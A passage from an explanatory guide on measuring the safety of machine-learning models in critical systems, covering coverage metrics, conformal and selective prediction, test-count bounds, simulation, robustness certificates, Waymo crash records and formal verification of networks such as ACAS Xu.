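| Diagnostic | A computer checks its own memory and processor for faults | The checks detect 95% of dangerous hardware faults, usually weighted by how often each fault occurs |
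| Table agreement | A network replaces a stored table of advice to pilots | The network gives the same advice as the table for 95% of entries |

None of these figures measures the rate of dangerous failures, and a higher figure doesn't always mean a safer model. For example, raising a model's selective coverage usually raises its error rate, because the model then gives results for more scans on which it has lower confidence.

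### Prediction sets that contain the right answer

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of possible answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the usual procedure. Suppose a developer wants a skin-lesion model's sets to contain the right diagnosis 90% of the time. The developer collects 999 new images with known diagnoses, called calibration data. Each image's score is one minus the probability the model gave to the right diagnosis, so a higher score means a larger error. The developer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 900th. If that score is 0.8, the set for each new patient will contain every diagnosis the model gives a probability of at least 0.2.

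The set contains the right diagnosis whenever the new patient's score is no higher than the 900th. Now suppose that the new patient and the 999 earlier ones are "exchangeable", meaning that every order in which the 1,000 cases could have arrived is equally likely. Then the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, and 900 of those ranks are low enough. The chance is therefore 90%. In general, with *n* calibration cases, an allowed error rate α and no tied scores,

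1 − α ≤ P(the set contains the right answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

This argument assumes nothing about the model, so it works even for a black box or a bad model, but a bad model needs larger sets, which may be useless. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives the example of a test with two possible results, benign and malignant. A developer could reach 90% coverage with 80% correct single answers, 10% sets containing both results and 10% wrong answers, or with 90% sets containing both results and 10% wrong answers. The second model would tell doctors almost nothing, so an assessor should ask how large the sets are.

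The 90% is also an average over all inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which the sets always contain the right answer for one group, 90% of people, and never for the remaining 10%. Coverage would still be 90% overall. Mehrtens and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in a model that distinguishes seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target, but the sets contained the right answer too rarely for melanoma, the dangerous diagnosis, and more often than necessary for ordinary moles.

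The same thing can happen with measurements. Suppose the braking camera estimates distances, and the developer allows a margin of 3 metres either side of every estimate. The resulting range might contain the true distance 91% of the time in clear weather but only 71% of the time in heavy spray. If spray makes up 5% of driving, overall coverage is still 90%. *Marginally Useful* (Cotton, 2026) describes this as the usual result of a fixed margin, which covers easy inputs too often and hard ones too rarely.

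A developer can calibrate each group separately, but this requires enough labelled cases from every group, and dangerous conditions are often rare. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that no method can guarantee the target for individual inputs without further assumptions.

The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so coverage with a particular set may fall below the target. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 90% target, true coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that if the cases are independent, the chance that true coverage is at least Δ below the target is at most e^(−2*n*Δ²), where *n* is the number of calibration cases. For 1,000 cases and a shortfall of five percentage points, this bound is under 1%.

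Exchangeability fails when the model moves to a place with different patients, equipment or weather. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) used records from a hospital in India to build five models that detect kidney disease, and set a 90% coverage target. On held-out patients from the same records, coverage ranged from 80% to 98%. On patients from a Boston hospital, it fell to between 21% and 25%. This was a severe test, because the Boston records lacked seven of the 24 measurements and Eniolade filled them in with typical values from the Indian data. There were also only 97 Boston patients. Still, a doctor in Boston could not have predicted the drop from the original coverage figure.

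### Models that decline to answer

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs it answers, and the error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) developed a way to choose the threshold so that the error rate stays below a target with 99.9% probability, in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They tried it on a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories with 93.5% accuracy. With a target of 1%, the network answered 79% of new photographs and got 0.9% of those wrong. With a target of 5%, it answered 96% and got 4.9% wrong.

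The network's confidence does not perfectly predict its mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, compare real models with an ideal one that ranks all its correct answers above all its wrong ones. With 93.5% accuracy, the ideal model could answer 93.5% of the photographs without error. They also find that real models fall further short of this ideal when the data change, as may happen when a model is put into use.

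Some developers use conformal prediction for the same purpose, accepting an answer only if it is the only one in the prediction set. Mehrtens and colleagues advise against this because the conformal guarantee applies to all the prediction sets together and doesn't control the error rate among those with a single answer.

A coverage percentage also depends on how the data are weighted. *COVER* (2026) presents a selective method for labelling sleep stages, and calculates coverage for each person before averaging so that long recordings don't dominate. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 segments from one sleeper and 40 of 200 from another. Pooling the segments gives 78%, which obscures the model's 20% coverage for the second sleeper. Averaging over the two people gives 55%.

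An assessor also needs to know what happens to the inputs the model doesn't answer. A doctor can examine an unanswered scan the next day, but if a car's braking camera gives no answer at 110 km/h, something else has to brake within a second or two.

### How much a passing test proves

One test per combination of conditions is enough for domain coverage, but Stefani and colleagues call such coverage "necessary but not sufficient" for safety. Under their definition, a simulated flight covers the conditions it encounters even if it ends in a collision. A developer should therefore report test passes separately from coverage.

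Even a pass proves little by itself. If a system fails with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound, *u*, is the failure rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *u*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 9.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
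| 1,000 | 0.30% |

After a single pass, the developer can rule out only failure rates above 95%. A camera that fails 19 times out of 20 in heavy rain has a one-in-twenty chance of passing its only rain test. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the general form of this calculation, which also works when some tests fail. In 1,000 tests, one failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 0.30% to about 0.47%.

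The 0.30% applies to the overall failure rate only if the developer drew the 1,000 tests at random from the conditions of real use. Suppose the developer instead ran one test in each of 1,000 combinations, and half of all driving falls in one of them. A camera that failed 95% of the time in that combination and never anywhere else would fail in 47.5% of driving. It would still have a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and the report would then read "100% coverage, no failures".

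Someone has to set two numbers in advance that a coverage percentage does not provide: the failure budget and the highest acceptable chance of approving a model that exceeds it. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses both to define safety for models under deliberate attack.

### What the untested share allows

Let *c* be the share of real use that falls in tested conditions. If the failure rate is *r* in those conditions and *s* in the untested ones, then

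overall failure rate = *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*) × *s*.

The developer has no test results for *s*, but it can't exceed 1, so

overall failure rate ≤ *c* × *r* + (1 − *c*).

A model's overall failure rate is at most the covered share times the failure rate within it, plus the uncovered share. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) splits accuracy in the same way and calls the result a ceiling imposed by coverage. But the equation alone doesn't limit accuracy, since a model may do well in untested conditions. The upper bound on the failure rate describes the worst case, in which the model always fails in the uncovered share.

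Suppose an aircraft system spends 2% of its flying hours in untested conditions and never fails in the other 98%. The test results are then compatible with a failure in up to 2% of all hours. Against a budget of one failure in a billion hours,

0.02 ÷ 10⁻⁹ = 20,000,000.

Failures in the untested conditions alone could exceed the budget by a factor of 20 million. The true failure rate may be far lower, but the developer needs other evidence to show that. If the developer relies on a fallback system to take over in those conditions, the takeover can fail in at most one of every 20 million hours spent in them. That limit includes failures to detect that the aircraft has entered untested conditions, and reaching it would leave no budget for failures anywhere else. The developer could also narrow the operational design domain (ODD) to exclude those conditions, provided that the aircraft stays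 out of them.

The calculation works only if *c* is a share of use. Consider two braking cameras, each tested in 980 of 1,000 combinations. Suppose testing has shown that neither fails in more than 0.1% of the situations it meets in those combinations:

| | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, counting combinations equally | 98% | 98% |
| What the 20 gaps contain | The heaviest rain at top speed, at night | Ordinary motorway driving on wet roads |
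| Share of driving in the gaps | 0.01% | 30% |
| Coverage, weighted by exposure | 99.99% | 70% |
| Highest failure rate the evidence allows | 0.11% | 30% |

Testing 20 more combinations could greatly improve the evidence for camera B, but would add little to the evidence about camera A's average performance. Camera A may still be dangerous in a night-time storm, so an assessor who wants a limit on the risk in every condition should also ask for results from the untested combinations.

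According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), a developer who follows the car standard ISO 21448 has to know how likely the known hazardous scenarios are. Recordings made for training are a poor source for these probabilities. Pal and colleagues illustrate their method with a wristband that recognises activities. Forward falls make up 7.3% of the segments in their data, far more than in daily life, because the company that collected the data wanted examples of falls.

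Pal and colleagues also multiply each activity's share by the harm a mistake could do. With illustrative weights of 0.6 for climbing stairs and 1.0 for falling, falling accounts for more of the risk, although climbing stairs is slightly more common in the recordings. An assessor should ask to see the shares and harm weights separately, because a developer could lower the total by choosing a small weight for a condition with few tests.

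### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A developer can only assign weights to conditions on the list. The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how much of real use consists of situations that haven't turned up yet. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked on the problem at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The formula is

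unseen share of use ≈ *f*₁ ÷ *n*,

where *n* is the number of observations and *f*₁ is the number of types that occurred exactly once.

Suppose a developer records 10,000 separate encounters on the road and sorts them into types, such as "car cuts in" or "loose horse". If 150 types occurred only once, an estimated 150 ÷ 10,000, or 1.5%, of future encounters (about one in 67) would be of a type that the recordings don't contain.

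To see why this works, we can treat one of the 10,000 encounters, picked at random, as if it hadn't happened yet. It would be new to the developer only if its type appears nowhere among the other 9,999. That is true of exactly 150 encounters, so the chance is 1.5%, and the next real encounter should be new about as often.

The 1.5% can replace the uncovered share in the bound above. Even if the camera handled every known type perfectly, the recordings would not rule out failures in about 1.5% of encounters. A new type isn't necessarily dangerous, since the camera may brake for a loose horse without having seen one.

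The estimate is too imprecise to support a very small failure limit, such as one in a billion. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case average squared error at about 0.62 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the number of encounters. With 10,000 encounters, the typical error is up to 0.8 percentage points, about eight million times that limit. If no type occurred exactly once, the formula would give zero, but the developer could not conclude that no unseen types remained. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) warns against giving unseen cases a probability of zero, and adds that no estimator reliably keeps its error small relative to the true value for every possible pattern of rare events.

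Developers can also get a misleading estimate by counting the wrong things:

- **Designed tests.** If a developer runs exactly one test in each combination of conditions, every combination occurs once and the formula gives 100%. The observations have to be a random sample of real use.
- **Video frames.** A loose horse may appear in 50 successive frames. Hardly anything then occurs exactly once, and the estimate drops towards zero. Counting separate encounters avoids this.
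- **Broad categories.** If "animal on the road" is a single type, the first deer makes every later horse count as familiar.

A coverage percentage depends on how the data are categorized. Pal and colleagues sorted the same recordings of human movement into 14 activities, then into 44 combinations of activity and sensor angle, then into 78 combinations that also included how vigorous the movement was. At each step, more of the data fell into types with few examples. In a separate set of 275 hospital admissions, about 95% had a main diagnosis that occurred fewer than five times. They calculated these shares directly from the observed frequencies, so diagnoses that never appeared count as zero. The Good–Turing formula corrects this omission.

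More driving reduces the unseen share, but sometimes very slowly. If there are a great many types of hazard, each extremely rare, new ones keep appearing no matter how many the developer has dealt with. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that finding enough of them before release may then cost more than any developer can afford, even if the car handles every known hazard well.

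## Estimating failure rates by testing

The upper-bound calculation for a run of passed tests also works in reverse: a developer with a failure budget can use it to work out in advance how many trials the claim needs. If *p* is the highest failure rate allowed per trial, and the assessor accepts a probability α of approving a system that fails exactly that often, the number of failure-free trials, *n*, must satisfy

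(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ α, which for small *p* means *n* ≥ ln(1/α) ÷ *p*, approximately.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and ln(1/α) is almost exactly 3, so supporting a limit of one failure in 1,000 trials requires 3,000 trials without a failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A trial can be an image, a landing, a mile or an hour, as long as the trials are independent and resemble real use.

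| Limit | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | Time for 1,000 identical systems running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342 years |

A good system can easily fail such a test. If its true failure rate is a third of the limit, it has only a 37% chance of passing, and even a system ten times better than required fails about one time in four. The developer can instead plan a longer test that tolerates one failure, which takes 4.74 ÷ *p* trials at 95% confidence, but must choose it at the start. A developer who plans for no failures, sees one and then extends the test gets two chances to pass, and a system exactly at the limit would pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

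### The RAND calculation

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, applied this arithmetic to automated cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars are no worse, they would have to drive

3.00 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

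That is the easiest case. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles if the cars were as safe as human drivers. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, it would take about 5 billion miles to show that they were safer at all.

Less severe outcomes are easier to study because they happen more often. At 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, the rule of three requires about 3.9 million event-free miles for injuries and 1.6 million for crashes. But a fleet is unlikely to drive that far without a crash. Google's test cars had 11 in their first 1.3 million miles, so in practice developers have to compare rates.

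### Why testing stops short of one in a billion

Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is much harder to verify by testing. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for ten billion hours, on average, between failures. Observing one failure would take over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

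One possible shortcut is a "reliability growth model". As developers find and fix bugs during testing, the failure rate falls, and the model extends that trend to predict the rate after the latest fix. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to under 0.08% as the programmers removed bugs. According to the fitted trend, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But the 23rd bug would show up so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of running the program. The developer would also have to trust the trend at failure rates hundreds of billions of times lower than any in the data.

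Butler and Finelli found one exception. If a system makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to 1.3 years. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to test, and that someone also has to check whether each answer was right. For a learned model, that usually means labelling the test images.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also concluded, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, that testing alone cannot support such claims. A long run without failures is weak evidence that a system will survive a much longer one. If an assessor starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then after *t* hours without a failure, the chance of another *s* hours without one is *t* ÷ (*t* + *s*). After ten million hours without a failure, the chance of another ten million would be 50%, but the chance of another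 billion would be only about 1%.

In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that test results cannot give a low enough bound on the failure rate for avionics, but questions whether the software needs to be that reliable. If other parts of an aircraft catch 99 out of 100 dangerous outputs, the model can produce one every ten million hours and the aircraft will still meet a limit of one dangerous failure per billion hours. Testing the model to that level would still take 30 million failure-free hours, and someone would have to show that the other parts catch 99% of dangerous outputs.

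### Adding what the assessor already believes

The rule of three does not use anything the assessor knew before the test. Bayesian methods use that knowledge to assign a starting probability to each possible failure rate, then update those probabilities as results come in. When failures are rare, the conclusion depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and hardly anyone can justify a complete set of them.

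Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only a limited statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver." Many sets of starting probabilities fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion. For a test without deaths, the least favourable choice puts 90% of the probability exactly on the goal and the other 10% just above the limit. An unsafe car is hardest to detect when it barely misses the limit.

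Let θ be the starting confidence, *g* the goal and *p* the limit. To reach 95% confidence, the car has to drive

*n* ≈ ln(19 × (1 − θ) ÷ θ) ÷ (*p* − *g*)

miles without a death. With the human death rate as the limit and a hundredth of it as the goal, the results are:

| Confidence before driving that the car meets the goal | Miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
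| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues calculated the 10% and 90% cases, and the other two follow from the same formula. In the last row, an assessor who begins 95% confident needs no road test at all, so that confidence needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations, the record of similar systems, and proofs about a simple backup that can stop the car without using a learned model. They also show that, from this starting statement, no amount of driving without failures can support a claim that the failure rate is lower than the goal.

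Each death raises the required mileage much more under this method than in the standard calculation. After 43 deaths, the method requires 79 billion miles to support a limit 20% below the human rate, compared with 5 billion in the RAND analysis. In the least favourable case, a car that met its goal would almost never kill anyone, so each death is strong evidence that the car being tested did not meet it.

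Conservative assumptions can still produce an optimistic estimate. Zhao and colleagues show that prior probabilities that are the worst case for one question, such as the chance of meeting a limit, can be too optimistic for another, such as the expected failure rate. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that when logs count a monitor's failures but do not distinguish missed hazards from false alarms, even an assessor who tries to use them conservatively can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

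### Making rare failures common in simulation

Another way to shorten a test is to look where failures are likely and then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. If condition *x* has a share *P*(*x*) of real use and *Q*(*x*) of the tests, each failure counts *P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*) instead of 1:

estimated failure rate = the sum of *P*(*x*) ÷ *Q*(*x*) over all failed tests ÷ the number of tests.

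Suppose heavy spray makes up 0.01% of the situations a braking camera encounters. A developer runs 10,000 simulations, half of them in spray, and the camera fails in 50 of the spray runs and nowhere else. Each failure is weighted by spray's real share of situations divided by its share of the simulations, which is 0.0001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is therefore (50 × 0.0002) ÷ 10,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would have needed about a million runs to produce one failure.

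The saving depends on three assumptions. If spray actually makes up 0.1% of situations, the estimate is ten times too low. If the camera also fails in low sun and the developer ran few tests in those conditions, the estimate will probably miss those failures. If simulated spray is easier to see through than real spray, the estimate applies to the simulator rather than to real driving.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, applied a method of this kind to a network that finds runways in camera images. The limit was one missed runway in 10,000 approaches. A program chose which combinations of distance and descent angle to simulate, and fitted a simple model to predict where the network would fail. The team deliberately stopped the program after 33 rounds, when the estimated failure rate was 5.8 in 1,000, or 58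 times the limit. They suggested using the network only within two nautical miles of the runway, where it would meet the limit.

The team assumed how often each distance and angle occurs. Each approach also passes through a range of distances, so the share of distances and angles at which the network fails is not a failure rate per approach.

Simulation works well for showing that a system is bad. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated drives with the planning software from Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. The simulated car crashed about once every 240 miles, some 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. A 50% error in the simulator would hardly change that conclusion. But the planner received the true positions of everything around it, so the crash rate excludes failures of perception.

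### A proposed certificate for black-box models

Levy and Perl, in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose turning statistical tests into a legal certificate. The authority would set the acceptable failure rate, δ, and the range of input alterations that the model must withstand, ε. The developer would then run a statistical test that needs no access to the weights, and the model would pass if the upper bound on its failure rate was no higher than δ. Anyone with access to the model could repeat the test and challenge the result.

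The test combines two existing tools. RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) examines one image at a time:

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly, such as one of a pedestrian, and make many randomly altered copies within ε.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they do not, apply a mathematical transformation and check again.
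4. Use the average and spread of the scores to calculate how often a random alteration would push a wrong answer above a chosen confidence threshold.

gRoMA extends this to a whole category. It draws a random sample of pedestrian images, runs RoMA on each one the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. It then adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one.

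In their emergency braking example, Levy and Perl divide the limit of one failure in a billion hours between glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise:

total risk ≈ Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ,

where ωᵢ is the exposure weight of condition *i*. They give no values for glare or scratches, but if glare were present 5% of the time, scratches 1% and noise always, and each received a third of the budget, the allowed failure rates would be 6.7, 33 and 0.33 in a billion. The sum has no separate term for glare on a scratched lens, which may be worse than either alone. The example is a description of the procedure. Levy and Perl did not test a braking system, so there is no measured failure rate or certificate to assess.

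#### How many samples it would take

Levy and Perl write that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the sample size for a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence. The inequality is

P(true average exceeds measured average by *t* or more) ≤ e^(−2*nt*²).

Even if the measured average is zero, the margin *t* can be no larger than 10⁻⁹, so

*n* ≥ ln(100) ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images.

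At 1,000 images a second, this would take about 73 million years. Hoeffding's inequality is so demanding because it holds for any quantity between 0 and 1 and takes no advantage of failures being rare. A plain pass-or-fail test, with a random alteration of a random image each time, needs far fewer samples if none of them fails:

| Limit on failure rate | Failure-free samples needed (99% confidence) | Samples needed with Hoeffding's inequality |
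|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

At the same speed, a computer could process 4.6 billion images in under two months. But the developer would need billions of independent, correctly labelled images, since many copies of a few thousand pedestrians would mostly test the model on those pedestrians again. For a limit of one in 1,000, the proposal is practical with either calculation.

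#### What the bell curve contributes

RoMA can report tiny probabilities from a small number of copies because it fits a normal distribution to the observed scores and extrapolates far beyond them. Suppose that in 100 altered copies of an image, the network's confidence in the wrong answer averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest score would probably be about 0.33. A threshold of 0.50 is six standard deviations above the average, and under the fitted distribution, the chance of exceeding it is one in a billion.

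Now suppose the true curve has the same average and spread but slightly fatter tails (Student's *t* distribution with ten degrees of freedom). The chance of exceeding 0.50 is then about one in 38,000, roughly 27,000 times higher than under the normal curve. A hundred scores are usually too few to tell the two curves apart, so they could easily pass the normality check.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formal guarantee depends on this assumption and that random sampling can miss a narrow region of dangerous failures. If the scores are not normal, they suggest narrowing ε until they are, or checking every input where that is feasible. Narrowing ε may restore the guarantee, but it would not cover glare outside the new range, which the camera will still encounter.

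The evidence offered for RoMA's accuracy includes a comparison with an exact method on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact probabilities and took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours or ran out of time. In another comparison, on language models given text with typing errors, RoMA estimated success rates of 94.44% and 93.94%, and the true rates were 94.61% and 93.84%. RoMA was therefore accurate for models that failed about 5% to 6% of the time. But an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times a limit of one in a billion. To support the braking certificate, RoMA would have to be accurate for events that rare, and these comparisons do not test that.

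gRoMA also has a gap that better statistics would not close, because it applies RoMA only to images that the network already classifies correctly. If the network misses 2% of pedestrians in unaltered images, the calculation excludes those pedestrians, and the certified failure rate could still be close to zero. An assessor would have to add the ordinary error rate, which for most networks is far above one in a billion.

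PROSAC, the certification method that Feng and colleagues developed for deliberate attacks, does not rely on the bell curve. The developer starts by assuming that at least one setting of the attack defeats the model too often, then tests the settings on independent images. For each setting, the developer calculates the probability of seeing so few failures if that setting did defeat the model too often. The model passes only if the highest of these probabilities is below a set limit. This method also counts only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, and it covers only the kind of attack tested.

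### What driving records can show so far

Automated taxis have now driven about as far as the RAND calculation required. Waymo, which runs the largest American fleet, reports that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

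The approximate counts below are based on the percentage reductions and numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. The intervals are computed as if crashes were independent and the human benchmark were exact, so the real uncertainty is larger.

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,026 | 185 | 82% | 79% to 84% |
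| Airbag deployment | 435 | 78 | 82% | 78% to 86% |
| Serious injury or worse | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The evidence on serious injuries has become much stronger as mileage has grown. Waymo's peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. At the benchmark rate implied by the table, human drivers would have had about 12 such crashes over that distance and Waymo about two, which gives an interval of roughly 40% to 98% for the reduction. The study also compared 11 types of crash, and Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

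Deaths are still too rare to show a death rate below that of human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even with no deaths over that distance, the upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09. One death would raise the bound to 1.75. The national rate is also a rough comparison because it includes motorways and rural roads, whereas Waymo has used human benchmarks for surface streets.

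The same problem arises for serious injuries in individual cities. Atlanta accounts for 8.6 million of the miles. Human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance if the benchmark were the same everywhere, so even zero serious crashes there would not show that the cars were safer.

Other comparisons depend less on Waymo's choice of benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance. The small difference between these figures suggests that newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage.

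The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent body, studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), it found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin. An early study of 7.1 million miles found a smaller improvement for milder crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that study's results as 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury.

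These records are good evidence that the cars injure fewer people than human drivers in the places where they operate. The records could not have supported the first approval, because most of the miles came from carrying passengers. They also cover a whole vehicle with several kinds of sensors and backups, so they do not give a failure rate for any one network inside it.

### What invalidates the calculation

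A developer can run the right number of trials and still get a meaningless bound, for example by repeating the test on many candidate models. If 20 candidates all fail exactly as often as the limit allows, each has a 5% chance of passing a 95% test. With separate test data for each, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The developer can correct for this by fixing the number of candidates beforehand and running more trials. For 20 candidates, each test needs ln(400) ÷ *p* trials, about twice as many as for a single candidate.

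There is no such simple correction when developers study the failures, retrain the model and test it on the same images again. Durand and colleagues propose that a separate team hold the test set and describe the failures to the developers only in general terms, such as "long distances in haze". Even these descriptions reveal some information about the test set, so the team needs new images after enough rounds.

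A longer test does not correct for unrepresentative sampling. Suppose a camera fails only in rain, which makes up 10% of real driving but 1% of the test. If the test results bound the failure rate at one in 1,000, the bound for real driving is only one in 100. Running ten times as many tests with the same share of rain could give a tighter bound, but it would still be too low by a factor of ten.

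Treating similar trials as independent can also make the upper bound on the failure rate too low. Durand and colleagues had 3,488 test images from nine flights. If the network succeeded on all of them, treating every image as independent would give an upper bound of about 0.09% per image. But if haze or a dirty lens affects whole flights, the flights are the trials, and nine successes give an upper bound of about 28% per flight.

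After a software update, only some of the old evidence may still apply. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, one version of a car has driven the 69 million miles without a death needed to show that it is as safe as human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further driving. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million miles, and at 80% about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor had a strong prior belief that the old version met its safety goal, but has a weaker belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. The same figures apply when an unchanged car is moved to a new city with different roads and weather.

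## Proof and exhaustive checking

The next landing will differ slightly from every landing a developer has tested. A proof can cover every input in a defined region, including those nobody has tried. In formal verification, engineers give a program called a solver the network's weights, an input region, and a property that the outputs must have. The solver searches for a counterexample, an input in the region whose output breaks the property. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

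*Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a solver-based analysis of a Boeing network that steers an aircraft away from others. The solver proved that the aircraft always turns away from another aircraft less than 2,750 metres away that is flying in the same direction. It also found that the aircraft did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, behaviour the engineers had not intended.

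### How a solver bounds the outputs

Take an invented network that steers an aircraft back to the runway centreline. Its input, x, is the aircraft's offset, from −1 (one metre to the left) to 1 (one metre to the right). Its output, y, is the strength of the correction. It has two neurons of the common "ReLU" type, which replace negative numbers with zero:

- A = max(0, x)
- B = max(0, −x)
- y = A + B

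The developer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method computes the range of possible values at each step of the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, A and B each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This range is too loose to prove the claim, but it doesn't refute the claim, because y could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once.

The solver can split the problem into two cases. If x is zero or more, B is 0 and y equals x. If x is zero or less, A is 0 and y equals −x. In both cases y is at most 1, so the claim holds for every offset in the range.

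Another method replaces each neuron's bent graph with a straight line that lies on or above it. Between −1 and 1, max(0, x) never rises above (x + 1) ÷ 2, and max(0, −x) never rises above (1 − x) ÷ 2. Adding these gives

y ≤ (x + 1) ÷ 2 + (1 − x) ÷ 2 = 1.

The two x terms cancel, so the solver reaches the exact maximum without splitting. In deeper networks each line leaves some slack, which builds up from layer to layer. The best current tools therefore bound the output with lines, split the cases where the bound is too loose, and bound again.

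### ACAS Xu and the cost of a proof

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers calculate the best advice for each situation in advance and store it in a table. Even when reduced about 180-fold, the table takes up over 2 gigabytes, while a current flight management computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Engineers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs and five possible turn advisories.

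Katz and colleagues introduced *Reluplex* (2017), a solver that could handle networks ten times larger than earlier tools could, and tried it on ACAS Xu. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver temporarily allows a neuron's input and output to be inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a neuron into cases only when it has to. Some of the original ACAS Xu queries still took days, and others never finished.

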